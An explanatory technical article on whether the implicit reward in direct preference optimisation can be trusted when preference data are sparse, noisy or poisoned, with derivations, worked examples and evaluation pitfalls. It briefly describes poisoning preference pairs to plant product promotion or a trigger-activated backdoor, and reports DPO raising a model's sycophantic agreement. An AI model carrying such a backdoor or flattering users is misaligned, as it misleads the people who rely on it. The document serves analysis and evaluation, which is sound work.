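# How reliable the implicit reward in direct preference optimisation is when preference data are sparse, noisy or poisoned

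## How direct preference optimisation works and what can be wrong with its data

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. A developer collects prompts with two responses each, marks the better response in each pair, and trains the model to make it more probable relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented the method as a simpler substitute for an older procedure, in which developers first train a separate model to score responses and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. DPO has no separate scoring model, but anyone who has the language model from before and after training can compute how strongly the training favoured any response, and this score is called the implicit reward.

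Evaluators can use the implicit reward to examine what a model learned from training, such as whether it now favours flattering answers over accurate ones. The reliability of the result depends largely on the preference comparisons used in training, which may be few, mistaken or planted.

### Preference pairs, reward models and RLHF

DPO normally starts from a model that has learned to predict text and then, through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), to imitate good answers. The model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and researchers call it a policy in that role. A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The labels record only the order of the two responses, not how much better the chosen one is or whether either is good.

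To get from orders to numbers, developers need an assumption about how preferences arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a rater preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

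The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the one with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons alone cannot determine how good a response is in absolute terms.

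An explicit reward model is a network that estimates r(x, y). Developers often build it from the SFT model by adding a layer that outputs a single number. They train it to minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the pairs. This loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model then guides the policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts probability towards responses with high scores. The objective to maximise is

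expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

The reference policy is a frozen copy of the model from which this stage starts. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average, over responses the policy generates, of the log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence. Without the penalty, the policy could drift to strange responses on which the reward model is inaccurate, or collapse onto a handful of high-scoring ones. RLHF works, but it takes a lot of computing resources and is hard to tune. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, count four models that RLHF must hold in memory at once, against two for DPO.

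### The DPO loss and its gradient

DPO pursues the same objective without a reward model and, in its standard form, without generating any text during training. This is possible because the RLHF objective ties each reward function to one best policy, a relation that the next section derives. The relation also runs backwards, so a policy π and a reference policy π_ref together define a reward:

r̂(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

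This quantity, the implicit reward, is positive if training made the response more probable, negative if training made it less probable, and zero if its probability did not change. In standard DPO, the log-probability of a response is the sum over its tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a variant for the OLMo models that divides the log-ratio by the response's length.

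Put the implicit reward where the reward model's score used to be, and the result is the DPO loss for one pair, with y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one:

loss = −log σ(r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻)).

The difference inside the brackets is the implicit margin. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the natural log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowered that of the rejected response by 5. The implicit rewards are then 0.5 and −0.5, so the margin is 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a margin of 1 means a 73% chance that a rater prefers the chosen response.

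Each gradient step pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, and scales both pushes by β times σ(r̂(x, y⁻) − r̂(x, y⁺)). The sigmoid factor is one half for every pair at the start, when the policy and reference policy are identical. It falls to 0.27 for a pair with a margin of 1 and rises to 0.73 for a pair with a margin of −1, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

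"Wrongly" here means contrary to the label. The formula does not distinguish a difficult pair with a correct label from an easy pair with a false one. If a model has learned from the rest of the data that polite answers are preferred to insults, a single pair with the insult marked as chosen produces a negative margin and receives a large weight.

Rafailov and colleagues tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and had GPT-4 compare machine summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by people. The DPO model won about 61% of the comparisons, and a model trained by conventional RLHF won 57% at its best setting.

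Developers still use DPO, mostly as one of several training stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) place it between SFT and reinforcement learning, while *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) places it after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. *Ministral 3* (Mistral AI, 2026) ends with an online variant, in which the current policy generates both responses in each pair. Other developers leave DPO out. The recipe in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, finishes with reinforcement learning against programmed correctness checks.

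### Sparse, noisy and poisoned data

Many current preference datasets are labelled at least partly by rules or reward models instead of the standard method, in which a person reads two responses and picks one, and each method can introduce its own errors. For the 200,000 pairs behind the Olmo 3 Think model, Ettinger and colleagues always marked the answer from a 32-billion-parameter model as chosen and the answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter model in the same family as rejected. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) combines an in-house reward model for writing tasks with manual annotation for instruction following. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes about 50,000 samples labelled according to whether the answer was correct and whether the model used tools properly. *Ministral 3* replaces binary labels with a reward model's probability that each response is the better one, and the loss weights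 both responses accordingly.

Preference data are sparse when each pair has few labels or when the pairs cover few of the possible responses. If a restaurant with sixty dishes asks each guest once which of two dishes was better, the owner learns nothing about dishes that nobody compared. Where only one guest compared two dishes, the owner can't tell whether the answer reflects a strong general preference or that guest's mood. Even a very large dataset can be sparse in this sense. The dialogue dataset that Rafailov and colleagues took from the AI company Anthropic contains 170,000 conversations, each ending in one pair with one label.

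Noisy data contain unintended errors. For example, a tired annotator might mean to click on the left-hand response but click on the right-hand one. This produces a label flip, in which the chosen and rejected responses are swapped.

Disagreement between raters does not necessarily indicate noise, because the Bradley–Terry model predicts frequent disagreement when two responses have similar rewards. When Rafailov and colleagues asked people to compare DPO summaries with those of the conventional RLHF model, two raters agreed 65% of the time. Agreement rose to 87% in another comparison, where one set of summaries came from the RLHF model at a setting that made its output far worse. A minority judgement may reflect an honest difference in taste when two responses are close in quality, but it is more likely to be a mistake when one is clearly better. With only one label per pair, an analyst cannot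 tell a difference in taste from a mistake, so noise is harder to detect in sparse data.

Some unintended errors are also systematic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after the DPO stage. Training only on pairs labelled by a rule that prefers a larger model's response to a smaller model's produced more of this behaviour than training only on pairs judged by a GPT model. This did not require flipped labels, because responses from two different models differ in many ways besides quality, and DPO can learn any difference that is consistent across the pairs. Adding more pairs of the same kind would not average out such an error.

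Poisoned data contain errors that an adversary chose. An attacker on preference data might flip existing labels or insert new pairs in which the chosen response always recommends a certain product. The attacker may also want to create a backdoor, which is unwanted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. Random flips partly cancel out because they push the model in different directions, whereas poisoned pairs can all push it in the same direction. Attackers have an opportunity to do this because developers share data. *Jais 2* (2026), for instance, describes a set of over 200,000 pairs that started from public preference collections.

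### What "reliable" can mean

People who call an implicit reward reliable may have any of three properties in mind, and a model can have one without the others.

The weakest standard of reliability is fit to the training labels, which means that the chosen response has the higher implicit reward in the training pairs. This is easy to check and requires no new data. However, a model that has learned every flipped label also fits the labels perfectly, and a close fit on poisoned pairs means that the attack has worked.

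A stronger property is ranking unseen responses correctly, that is, in the order the true preferences would give. The true preferences are rarely available. Rafailov and colleagues had them in one experiment, on film reviews, because a sentiment classifier had produced the labels. With human preferences, evaluators usually use pairs held out from training. If these come from the same source as the training pairs, they probably contain the same errors, and a high score on them may show only that the model has learned how that source labels pairs.

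The third property is how well the implicit reward predicts what the policy will write. It is inherently limited here because it measures how far a response's probability has moved from the reference policy, while output depends on the probability itself. Suppose the reference policy gives response A a probability of 1 in 1,000 and response B a probability of 1 in 10. If training doubles the first and halves the second, A has the higher implicit reward, but the policy is still 25 times as likely to write B.

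*Index SLM Technical Report* compared refusals written by people with refusals the model itself had produced under instruction, using each as the chosen responses in safety training. Both sets of pairs expressed a preference for refusing unsafe requests. But the human refusals were improbable under the SFT model, and training the model towards them inflated its refusal rate and made it forget other abilities, so the developers chose the model's own refusals.

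The margin can also grow while the chosen response becomes less probable. As *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) points out, this happens whenever both responses lose probability and the rejected one loses more. Suppose β is again 0.1, and the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 5 and that of the rejected response by 15. The margin is then 1, as in the earlier example, and the loss is also the same, but the policy is about 150 times less likely to write the response that raters preferred. Researchers call this likelihood displacement, and Xiao and colleagues report that studies of standard DPO have observed the probability of chosen responses falling during training. The lost probability goes to other responses, possibly ones that no rater compared.

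## When a policy and a reward carry the same information

DPO needs no separate reward model because, under the RLHF objective, a reward function and its optimal policy determine each other almost completely. Given the optimal policy and the reference policy, one can calculate the reward up to a constant that comparisons cannot reveal. This result assumes an ideal policy fitted to ideal data, so a real model's implicit reward can differ from the true reward when either the policy or the data is not ideal.

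### From a reward to a policy and back

Take one prompt x and some reward function r. The RLHF objective for that prompt is

Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where the sums run over all possible responses y. Now define a new policy by reweighting the reference policy:

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

Responses with high rewards gain probability and responses with low rewards lose it. Dividing by Z(x), the partition function, makes the probabilities sum to 1. With this definition the objective becomes

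β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r).

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π_r.

Rafailov and colleagues took this solution from earlier work. It is hard to use directly, because computing Z(x) means summing over every possible response. Their contribution was to solve the equation for the reward instead. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

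r(x, y) = β log [π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The first term on the right is the implicit reward of π_r. The second is still unknown, but it is the same for every response to the prompt, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from another:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂).

The Bradley–Terry model uses only this difference in reward between two responses, so the policy and the reference policy are enough to express the probability of any preference. Fitting the policy to the preference labels by maximum likelihood yields the DPO loss.

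Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and β is 1. The best policy then has probabilities of about 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, and its implicit rewards are −0.31, 0.69 and −1.31. Each is the true reward minus 1.31, which is log Z(x), so the differences between them are exactly right. The implicit reward of A is negative even though its true reward is 1. A negative value means only that the response's true reward is below β log Z(x), a kind of average reward under the reference policy, weighted towards the best responses.

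### The constant for each prompt

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if the difference between them depends on the prompt alone. They prove in two lemmas that equivalent rewards produce the same preference probabilities under the Bradley–Terry model and have the same best policy under the RLHF objective. The second result follows from the formula for π_r, because adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor.

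Theorem 1 of "Direct Preference Optimization" (Rafailov et al., 2023) states that, under mild assumptions, every class of equivalent rewards contains a member of the form β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] for some policy π. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the class gives this member. A reward written in terms of a policy can therefore represent any pattern of preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward model can. The theorem also covers the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings of several responses.

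Explicit reward models have the same undetermined constant. Rafailov and colleagues note that earlier developers set it by making the average reward zero for each prompt. In DPO the reference policy sets it, because the average of exp(r̂/β) over the reference policy's responses must be 1 for every prompt.

For this reason an evaluator can't use implicit rewards to compare responses to different prompts. If the reference policy always answers a coding question equally well, the best policy doesn't shift probability among those answers, so their implicit rewards are all zero. But a mediocre answer to a medical question might have an implicit reward of 2 because the reference policy's usual answers are terrible.

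### What has to hold in practice

Theorem 1 guarantees that some policy carries the true reward. For a trained model to be that policy, five further things have to hold.

- Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. One number for each response then explains all the comparisons, so there is a true reward to recover.
- Some setting of the model's parameters produces the best policy for that reward. The reward is then realisable, and the policy can match every reward difference at once.
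- For each prompt, chains of compared pairs link the responses of interest. If raters compared A with B and C with D but never connected the two pairs, each pair would have its own unknown constant.
- There are enough labels for the observed preferences to approach the true probabilities. The minimum of the loss then lies at the true reward differences and not at an accident of sampling.
- Training reaches that minimum. If it stops early, the implicit reward also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

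With sparse data, the main risks are broken chains of comparisons and too few labels. The Bradley–Terry and realisability assumptions can fail even with unlimited correct data, so collecting more of the same comparisons doesn't fix them.

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses failures of the Bradley–Terry model. It starts from a standard fact about the logistic loss. If raters prefer y to y′ with probability η, and nothing restricts the model's prediction for that pair, then the expected loss is lowest when the predicted margin equals the log-odds, log [η / (1 − η)]. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds equal the reward difference. In general, they are determined by the raters' preferences and need not equal the reward difference.

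If margins come from rewards, then for any three responses P, Q and R, the margins of P over Q, Q over R and R over P must sum to zero. Wills and colleagues average the square of this sum over random triples and call the result triangle-curl. It is zero exactly when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

A clear ranking isn't enough to make it zero. Suppose 73% of raters prefer P to Q and 73% prefer Q to R, so both log-odds are 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds for P over R must then be 2, which is a preference of 88%. If only 73% of raters prefer P to R, no set of rewards fits all three pairs. When raters compare the pairs equally often, the best compromise keeps the order right but predicts 66% for P over Q, 66% for Q over R and 80% for P over R, instead of 73% for each.

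Pooling people with different tastes can do more damage. Suppose a third of raters rank the responses P, Q, R, a third rank them Q, R, P, and a third rank them R, P, Q. Two thirds then prefer P to Q, two thirds Q to R, and two thirds R to P. The best-fitting rewards are all equal, so DPO leaves the policy unchanged. An evaluator would see implicit rewards of zero, as if the raters had no preferences, although every pair had a two-to-one majority.

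A larger model does not solve this problem. Wills and colleagues prove that, if preference probabilities stay away from 0 and 1 and the scores are bounded, the lowest loss a network of any size can achieve exceeds the ideal by at least an amount proportional to triangle-curl. It is unclear how much this matters for real preference data, because they leave building a practical estimator of triangle-curl to future work.

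### When the policy cannot express the reward

*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) studies the opposite case, in which preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly but the policy is too restricted. The derivation above assumes that training can set the probability of each response separately, but a language model has too few parameters for this. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^50 possible ten-token responses, and a few billion parameters determine all their probabilities, so raising the probability of one response changes those of others.

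Gopalan and colleagues show what DPO finds in this situation. With unlimited data it picks, from the rewards that the policy can express, the one that minimises

Σ n(x, y, y′) × KL(true preference probability ‖ probability implied by the reward),

where n(x, y, y′) is the number of times that raters compared y with y′ for prompt x. They describe this as a weighted projection of the true reward onto the set of realisable rewards. If the true reward is in that set, every term can be zero at once and the weights make no difference. Otherwise DPO has to trade errors on some pairs against errors on others, and how often raters happened to compare each pair settles the trade.

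Their smallest example again has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0 and a uniform reference policy. This time the policy has a single parameter θ, and the probabilities of A, B and C are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Up to a constant, the implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0. Training can therefore produce the order A, C, B or the order B, C, A, but no value of θ produces the true order, which is B, A, C.

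Let β be 1, and suppose that raters compare only A and C. They prefer A 73% of the time because its reward is higher by 1. DPO matches that preference exactly by setting θ to 1. The same parameter that raises A also lowers B, the best response, to a probability of 0.09. The expected true reward falls from 1 to about 0.85, so training on correct labels has made the policy worse than the reference policy. The outcome for other choices of pairs is quite different:

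| Pairs that raters compare | θ | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| A and C only | 1 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 0.85 |
| A and B only | −0.5 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.31 | 1.20 |
| B and C only | −2 | 0.02, 0.87, 0.12 | 1.75 |
| All three equally often | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |

If the other two pairs share the remaining comparisons equally, DPO moves in the wrong direction once A against C makes up more than about 65% of the total. At exactly that share, it doesn't move at all. According to Gopalan and colleagues, *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) had earlier given an example in which DPO with a restricted policy also stayed at the reference policy, but the example depended on a symmetric reward. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang,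 Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws a more general lesson from the same work, that DPO favours behaviours that are statistically easy to tell apart over those that raters value.

DPO still sets θ to about 0.9 even if raters devote 1% of comparisons to each of the other pairs, which include B. With unlimited data, those comparisons are enough for a separate reward model to learn all three rewards. RLHF with that reward model and the same one-parameter policy would set θ to about −1, which gives B a probability of 0.66 and raises the expected reward to 1.42. DPO and RLHF therefore move the policy in opposite directions, even though the data are unlimited, the reference policy covers every response and DPO minimises its loss exactly.

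In this example, the policy at θ = −1 is the best one available under the RLHF objective, yet its implicit rewards still rank C above A. A good policy can therefore have a misleading implicit reward when the true reward isn't realisable, so good output from a model doesn't show that its implicit reward ranks responses correctly.

It is unclear how far this extends to language models. A policy with one parameter for three responses is an extreme case, and Gopalan and colleagues' general analysis applies when β is large enough to keep the policy close to the reference policy. Large models can usually fit the margins of all their training pairs, because they have far more parameters than pairs. They fall short on the much larger set of responses that nobody compared, whose implicit rewards change as a side effect of fitting those pairs.

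### AuxDPO

To correct the problem, Gopalan and colleagues add variables to the DPO loss. Their method, AuxDPO, uses the fact that RLHF ignores some differences between rewards when the policy is restricted. Near the reference policy, two rewards lead RLHF to the same parameters if their difference δ satisfies

average of δ(x, y) ∇log π_ref(y | x) = 0,

where the average is over responses from the reference policy and the gradient ∇ is with respect to the model's parameters.

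In the three-response case the gradient is 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C, so the condition is that δ has the same value for A and B. The true rewards of 1, 2 and 0 then split into two parts. The policy can express −0.5, 0.5 and 0 with θ at −0.5, and the remainder of 1.5, 1.5 and 0 satisfies the condition. If training can adjust δ as well as θ, it can fit every pair exactly, and θ ends at −0.5 however often raters compared each pair, as long as the comparisons link all three responses. The exact RLHF answer at β = 1 is about −1. AuxDPO moves θ in the right direction but stops at −0.5 because its condition is an approximation that becomes accurate only for large β.

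For a language model, AuxDPO gives each training response an auxiliary number, adds it to the response's implicit reward inside the loss and penalises departures from the condition. If the model has more parameters than there are training responses, usually only all-zero auxiliary numbers satisfy the condition exactly, so too strong a penalty would turn the method back into DPO.

Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on Llama models with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. The benchmarks were RewardBench 2, which consists of chosen and rejected responses, and MMLU-Pro, whose multiple-choice questions they turned into pairs of right and wrong answers. They trained each model either on a separate part of the test benchmark or on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. AuxDPO outperformed DPO in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data.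 The largest differences came after training on UltraFeedback. For example, DPO then lowered the Qwen model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 8% relative to the starting model, while AuxDPO raised it by 18%.

The 8-billion-parameter model also answered MMLU-Pro questions directly. Its accuracy was 25% before training, and after training on UltraFeedback it was 27% with DPO and 39% with AuxDPO. IPO, a DPO variant with a different loss, scored higher than AuxDPO in at least one of the combinations tested.

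These results are consistent with the theory but don't confirm it, because extra variables can also help by absorbing odd labels, and the experiments don't separate that effect from correcting the problem caused by restricted policies. The pair tests measured likelihood ranking, so they don't show whether AuxDPO makes the implicit reward more accurate. It may not, because AuxDPO's estimate of the true reward is the implicit reward plus δ, and δ exists only for the training responses. An evaluator who computes the usual log-ratio gets the implicit reward alone, which in the three-response case still ranks C above A.

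### How a separate reward model changes the comparison

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare how much data the two methods need. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d_R fixed features of the prompt and response, and that the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of d_P features, up to normalisation. Their measure of failure is the gap in expected true reward between the trained policy and the best possible one. With n comparisons and exact optimisation, and leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors, the statistical part of the gap is of order

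√(d_R / n) for RLHF and d_P / (βn) for DPO.

The KL penalty also adds error to both methods, and this error tends to increase with β. RLHF can reduce it by making β very small, but DPO can't, because the rest of DPO's error has β in the denominator. The best compromise for DPO is to make β proportional to √(d_P / n), which brings its error to order √(d_P / n). Which method does better then depends on whether the reward or the policy has more dimensions. If what raters like depends on a few features, such as accuracy and politeness, but producing the text takes many more, RLHF needs fewer comparisons.

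With β fixed, which bound is smaller depends on the amount of data. If β is 0.1 and both methods have 100 dimensions, 1,000 comparisons give a bound of about 0.32 for RLHF and 1 for DPO. Both bounds are 0.1 with 10,000 comparisons, and with a million they are 0.01 for RLHF and 0.001 for DPO. These figures leave out the constants, so they show only how the errors scale. The DPO bound also holds only when there are enough comparisons. Nika and colleagues observe that language models usually have fewer comparisons than dimensions, and in that range the RLHF bound is smaller.

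Some of Nika and colleagues' results seem to contradict those of Gopalan and colleagues because the two papers restrict different things. Nika and colleagues limit what the reward model can express but assume that the policy class contains the best policy, so DPO benefits from skipping the reward model. When the true reward isn't a weighted sum of the chosen features, they find that RLHF has an error that more data can't remove, while DPO can shrink its error by lowering β as n increases. Gopalan and colleagues limit the policy instead and let the reward model learn the true reward. Even for realisable rewards, the DPO bound requires the policy's features to be able to express everything that the reward's features can, and this condition fails in the three-response example.

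Real systems have both limitations, so neither paper shows which method is better in general. The bounds of Nika and colleagues concern the reward that a policy earns, not the accuracy of the implicit reward.

### Whether the best policy must prefer the chosen response

Yang and colleagues claim that the equivalence of DPO and RLHF needs another condition, which earlier work overlooked. Write δ for the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. According to the closed-form solution, the best RLHF policy has

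δ_best = δ_ref + (true reward difference) / β.

If the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response, δ_ref is so negative that δ_best is negative too. The best RLHF policy is then still more likely to write the rejected response than the preferred one. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO and RLHF pursue the same objective if and only if this never happens in the training data. When it does, they say, RLHF stops at δ_best while DPO keeps increasing δ.

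This doesn't hold for an unrestricted policy with full data. Suppose the true reward difference is 1, β is 0.1 and δ_ref is −20. RLHF ends at δ = −20 + 1/0.1 = −10. For DPO, the Bradley–Terry model implies that 73% of labels favour one response and 27% the other. The majority labels push the margin up in proportion to 0.73 × σ(−margin), and the minority labels push it down in proportion to 0.27 × σ(margin). These balance when the margin is 1, whatever the value of δ_ref. At β = 0.1, a margin of 1 means δ has risen by 10, so DPO also ends at −10. Wills and colleagues' result that the ideal margin equals the log-odds leads to the same conclusion.

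To show that the RLHF policy isn't optimal for DPO, Yang and colleagues construct a policy with a larger margin on the offending pair and calculate that its loss is lower. The proof has a gap because this calculation omits the minority of labels that favour the rejected response. When those labels are included, any margin above the true reward difference raises the expected loss. The calculation also never uses the assumption that δ_best is negative. If the calculation were valid, it would apply equally to pairs where the best policy does prefer the chosen response, and DPO would never match RLHF. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues themselves accept that the algebraic substitution behind DPO is correct whatever the sign of δ_best.

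Their description of DPO does fit a dataset with one label per pair and a policy flexible enough to treat every pair separately. The margin can then grow indefinitely because there are no minority labels to limit it. But this growth comes from having too few labels, and it happens just as readily when the reference policy already prefers the chosen response.

Yang and colleagues show that a correct implicit reward may not be enough to overcome a weak reference policy. For preference pairs evaluated on an instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with β at 0.1, they estimate that δ_best is negative for 45.5% of the pairs. The standard deviation of δ_ref was about 47, whereas the reward difference divided by β averaged only 0.20. Raising a pair from δ = −47 to zero would require an implicit margin of 4.7, which corresponds to 99% of raters preferring the chosen response. If the real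 preference is weaker, DPO and RLHF should both leave the rejected response more likely than the chosen one.

The exact figure of 45.5% is somewhat uncertain. An average of 0.20 at β = 0.1 means an average reward difference of 0.02, which under the Bradley–Terry model is a preference of 50.5%. Raters that close to indifferent would provide almost no information, so the reward scores were probably not on the Bradley–Terry scale. Larger differences would reduce the share of such pairs, but δ_ref varies so widely that many would remain.

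Yang and colleagues also deliberately made the reference policy worse by fine-tuning the model on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. They then ran DPO on the rest with the original labels. They evaluated the results with AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares responses with those of a baseline model, with a correction for length. DPO won 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0% of comparisons at the three levels of corruption. The decline isn't steady, and more corruption also left fewer pairs for DPO.

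Their alternative, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), won 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. CPO subtracts an extra amount from the margin inside the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻) − γ [1/π_ref(y⁺ | x) + 1/π_ref(y⁻ | x)]).

The coefficient γ sets the strength of the correction, which is larger for responses to which the reference policy assigns low probability. The loss becomes small only when the policy favours the chosen response by more than DPO would require. With the ordinary reference policy, the advantage of CPO over DPO was much smaller (26.6% for CPO and 25.1% for DPO), though a different judge scored that test. Long responses may have probabilities below e^(−100), which would make the correction enormous if the formula were applied literally, so the experiments presumably used a normalised version.

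When the premises hold, the implicit reward margin from a DPO policy estimates the reward difference. Under CPO, the margin also includes the policy's response to the correction, so an evaluator who treated it as a reward difference would tend to overstate how strongly raters prefer the chosen response, most of all where the reference policy was weakest.

### What a finite dataset guarantees

Wills and colleagues put several of these sources of error into one bound. It covers neural networks that assign a score between −B and B to each response and then reweight the reference policy by those scores. With probability at least 1 − α, the expected loss of the best-fitting network exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most

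approximation error + triangle-curl / 24 + 8 × complexity + 2M √(log(2/α) / (2n)),

where M = log(1 + e^(2B)). The approximation error shrinks as the network grows. The complexity term measures how well the network could fit random labels, and it shrinks with more data but can rise with the size of the network. If training stops short of the minimum, the remaining optimisation error is added to the total.

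They then use the excess loss to bound implicit reward accuracy over the whole population of comparisons, counting a tie as half correct. The accuracy falls short of the best achievable by at most the square root of twice the excess loss. The resulting guarantee is weak. With B = 1, 95% confidence and 100,000 comparisons, the last term of the bound on excess loss is about 0.018, which alone allows a shortfall of 19 percentage points. A million comparisons would reduce that to 11 points. The true shortfall may be far smaller, because the bound has to cover the worst case, but the theory alone can't show that an implicit reward trained on a dataset of ordinary size is close to the best achievable accuracy.

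The bound also assumes that the comparisons are independent, that both responses in a pair come from the same distribution and that raters are never unanimous. The Olmo 3 pairs described earlier fit these assumptions poorly, because the larger model's response was always the chosen one. Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only new comparisons drawn in the same way as the training data, and a trained policy may write responses that rarely or never appear in such comparisons.

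## How an evaluator computes and scores the implicit reward

To compute an implicit reward, an evaluator needs checkpoints (saved versions) of the trained policy and its reference policy, and a way to read the probability that each assigns to a given text. The calculation takes little computing power, but several ordinary mistakes change the result without causing an error message. Evaluators can score the result in more than one way, and people often confuse two of these methods.

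### The calculation

1. Format the prompt with the chat template used in training, which adds the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, and append the response.
2. Run both models on exactly the same tokens. Neither model generates text. At each position, read off the log-probability that it gives to the token that actually comes next.
3. For each model, sum these log-probabilities over the response. Leave out the prompt, and include the token that ends the response if training included it.
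4. Subtract the reference policy's sum from the policy's sum and multiply by β.
5. Do the same for other responses to the same prompt and compare the results. Rewards for different prompts aren't comparable, because each prompt has its own unknown constant.

Here is an example with two responses to one prompt and β at 0.1:

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the policy | −120 | −90 |
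| Log-probability under the reference policy | −125 | −91 |
| Difference | 5 | 1 |
| Implicit reward | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A's implicit reward is higher by 0.4. Since σ(0.4) is 0.60, the modelled chance that a rater prefers A is 60%. But the policy is still about ten trillion times as likely to write B, because B's log-probability is higher by 30. Training raised A's log-probability more than B's, but B's started 34 higher.

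The order of the responses doesn't depend on β. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models, leaves β out and compares the log-ratios directly. An evaluator who doesn't know β can still rank responses, but can't turn the differences between log-ratios into preference probabilities.

### What spoils the result

The most damaging mistake is to use the wrong reference checkpoint. Suppose the evaluator replaces the SFT model with the pretrained model it was trained from, and the pretrained model gives A a log-probability of −130 and B one of −105. The computed rewards are then 1.0 for A and 1.5 for B, so B scores higher. These rewards include the changes made by supervised fine-tuning as well as those made by DPO.

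An evaluator cannot tell from the output whether the reference policy was the correct one. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a policy is always the best policy for its own log-ratio against any reference policy that gives some probability to everything the policy can write. The formula therefore returns a legitimate reward function for any such reference, but only the correct reference gives the reward function that DPO fitted to the preference data.

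The right reference checkpoint may be hard to find. When the SFT model behind a preference dataset isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a model on the chosen responses and using it as the reference policy. An evaluator then needs a copy of that fine-tuned model.

Training after DPO causes a similar problem. In Olmo 3's recipe, for example, reinforcement learning follows DPO, so the log-ratio between the final model and the SFT model mixes the effects of both stages. The evaluator should use the checkpoint from immediately after DPO. Developers also sometimes merge models by averaging their parameters. The evaluator can still compute a log-ratio for the merged model, but that log-ratio no longer results from fitting one set of preference pairs.

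Changing the chat template changes the text on which both models condition their predictions. Even an extra line break may matter, because the policy was trained on preferences in one format and its outputs may reflect them less strongly in another. The two models must also receive the same tokens, so an evaluator shouldn't use each model's own default template.

Averaging log-probabilities over tokens, instead of summing them, can reverse the ranking of two responses. Suppose training raised the log-probability of a 300-token response by 6 and that of a 50-token response by 2. With β at 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.6 and 0.2. The increases per token are 0.02 and 0.04, so averaging scores the shorter response higher. Averaging is right only if the training loss also averaged, as in the OLMo variant mentioned earlier.

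Rounding matters too, because the implicit reward is a small difference between large numbers. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values just below 1,000 are 4 apart. Storing a long response's total log-probability in that format could therefore erase a difference of 1. Summing in 32-bit arithmetic avoids most of this error.

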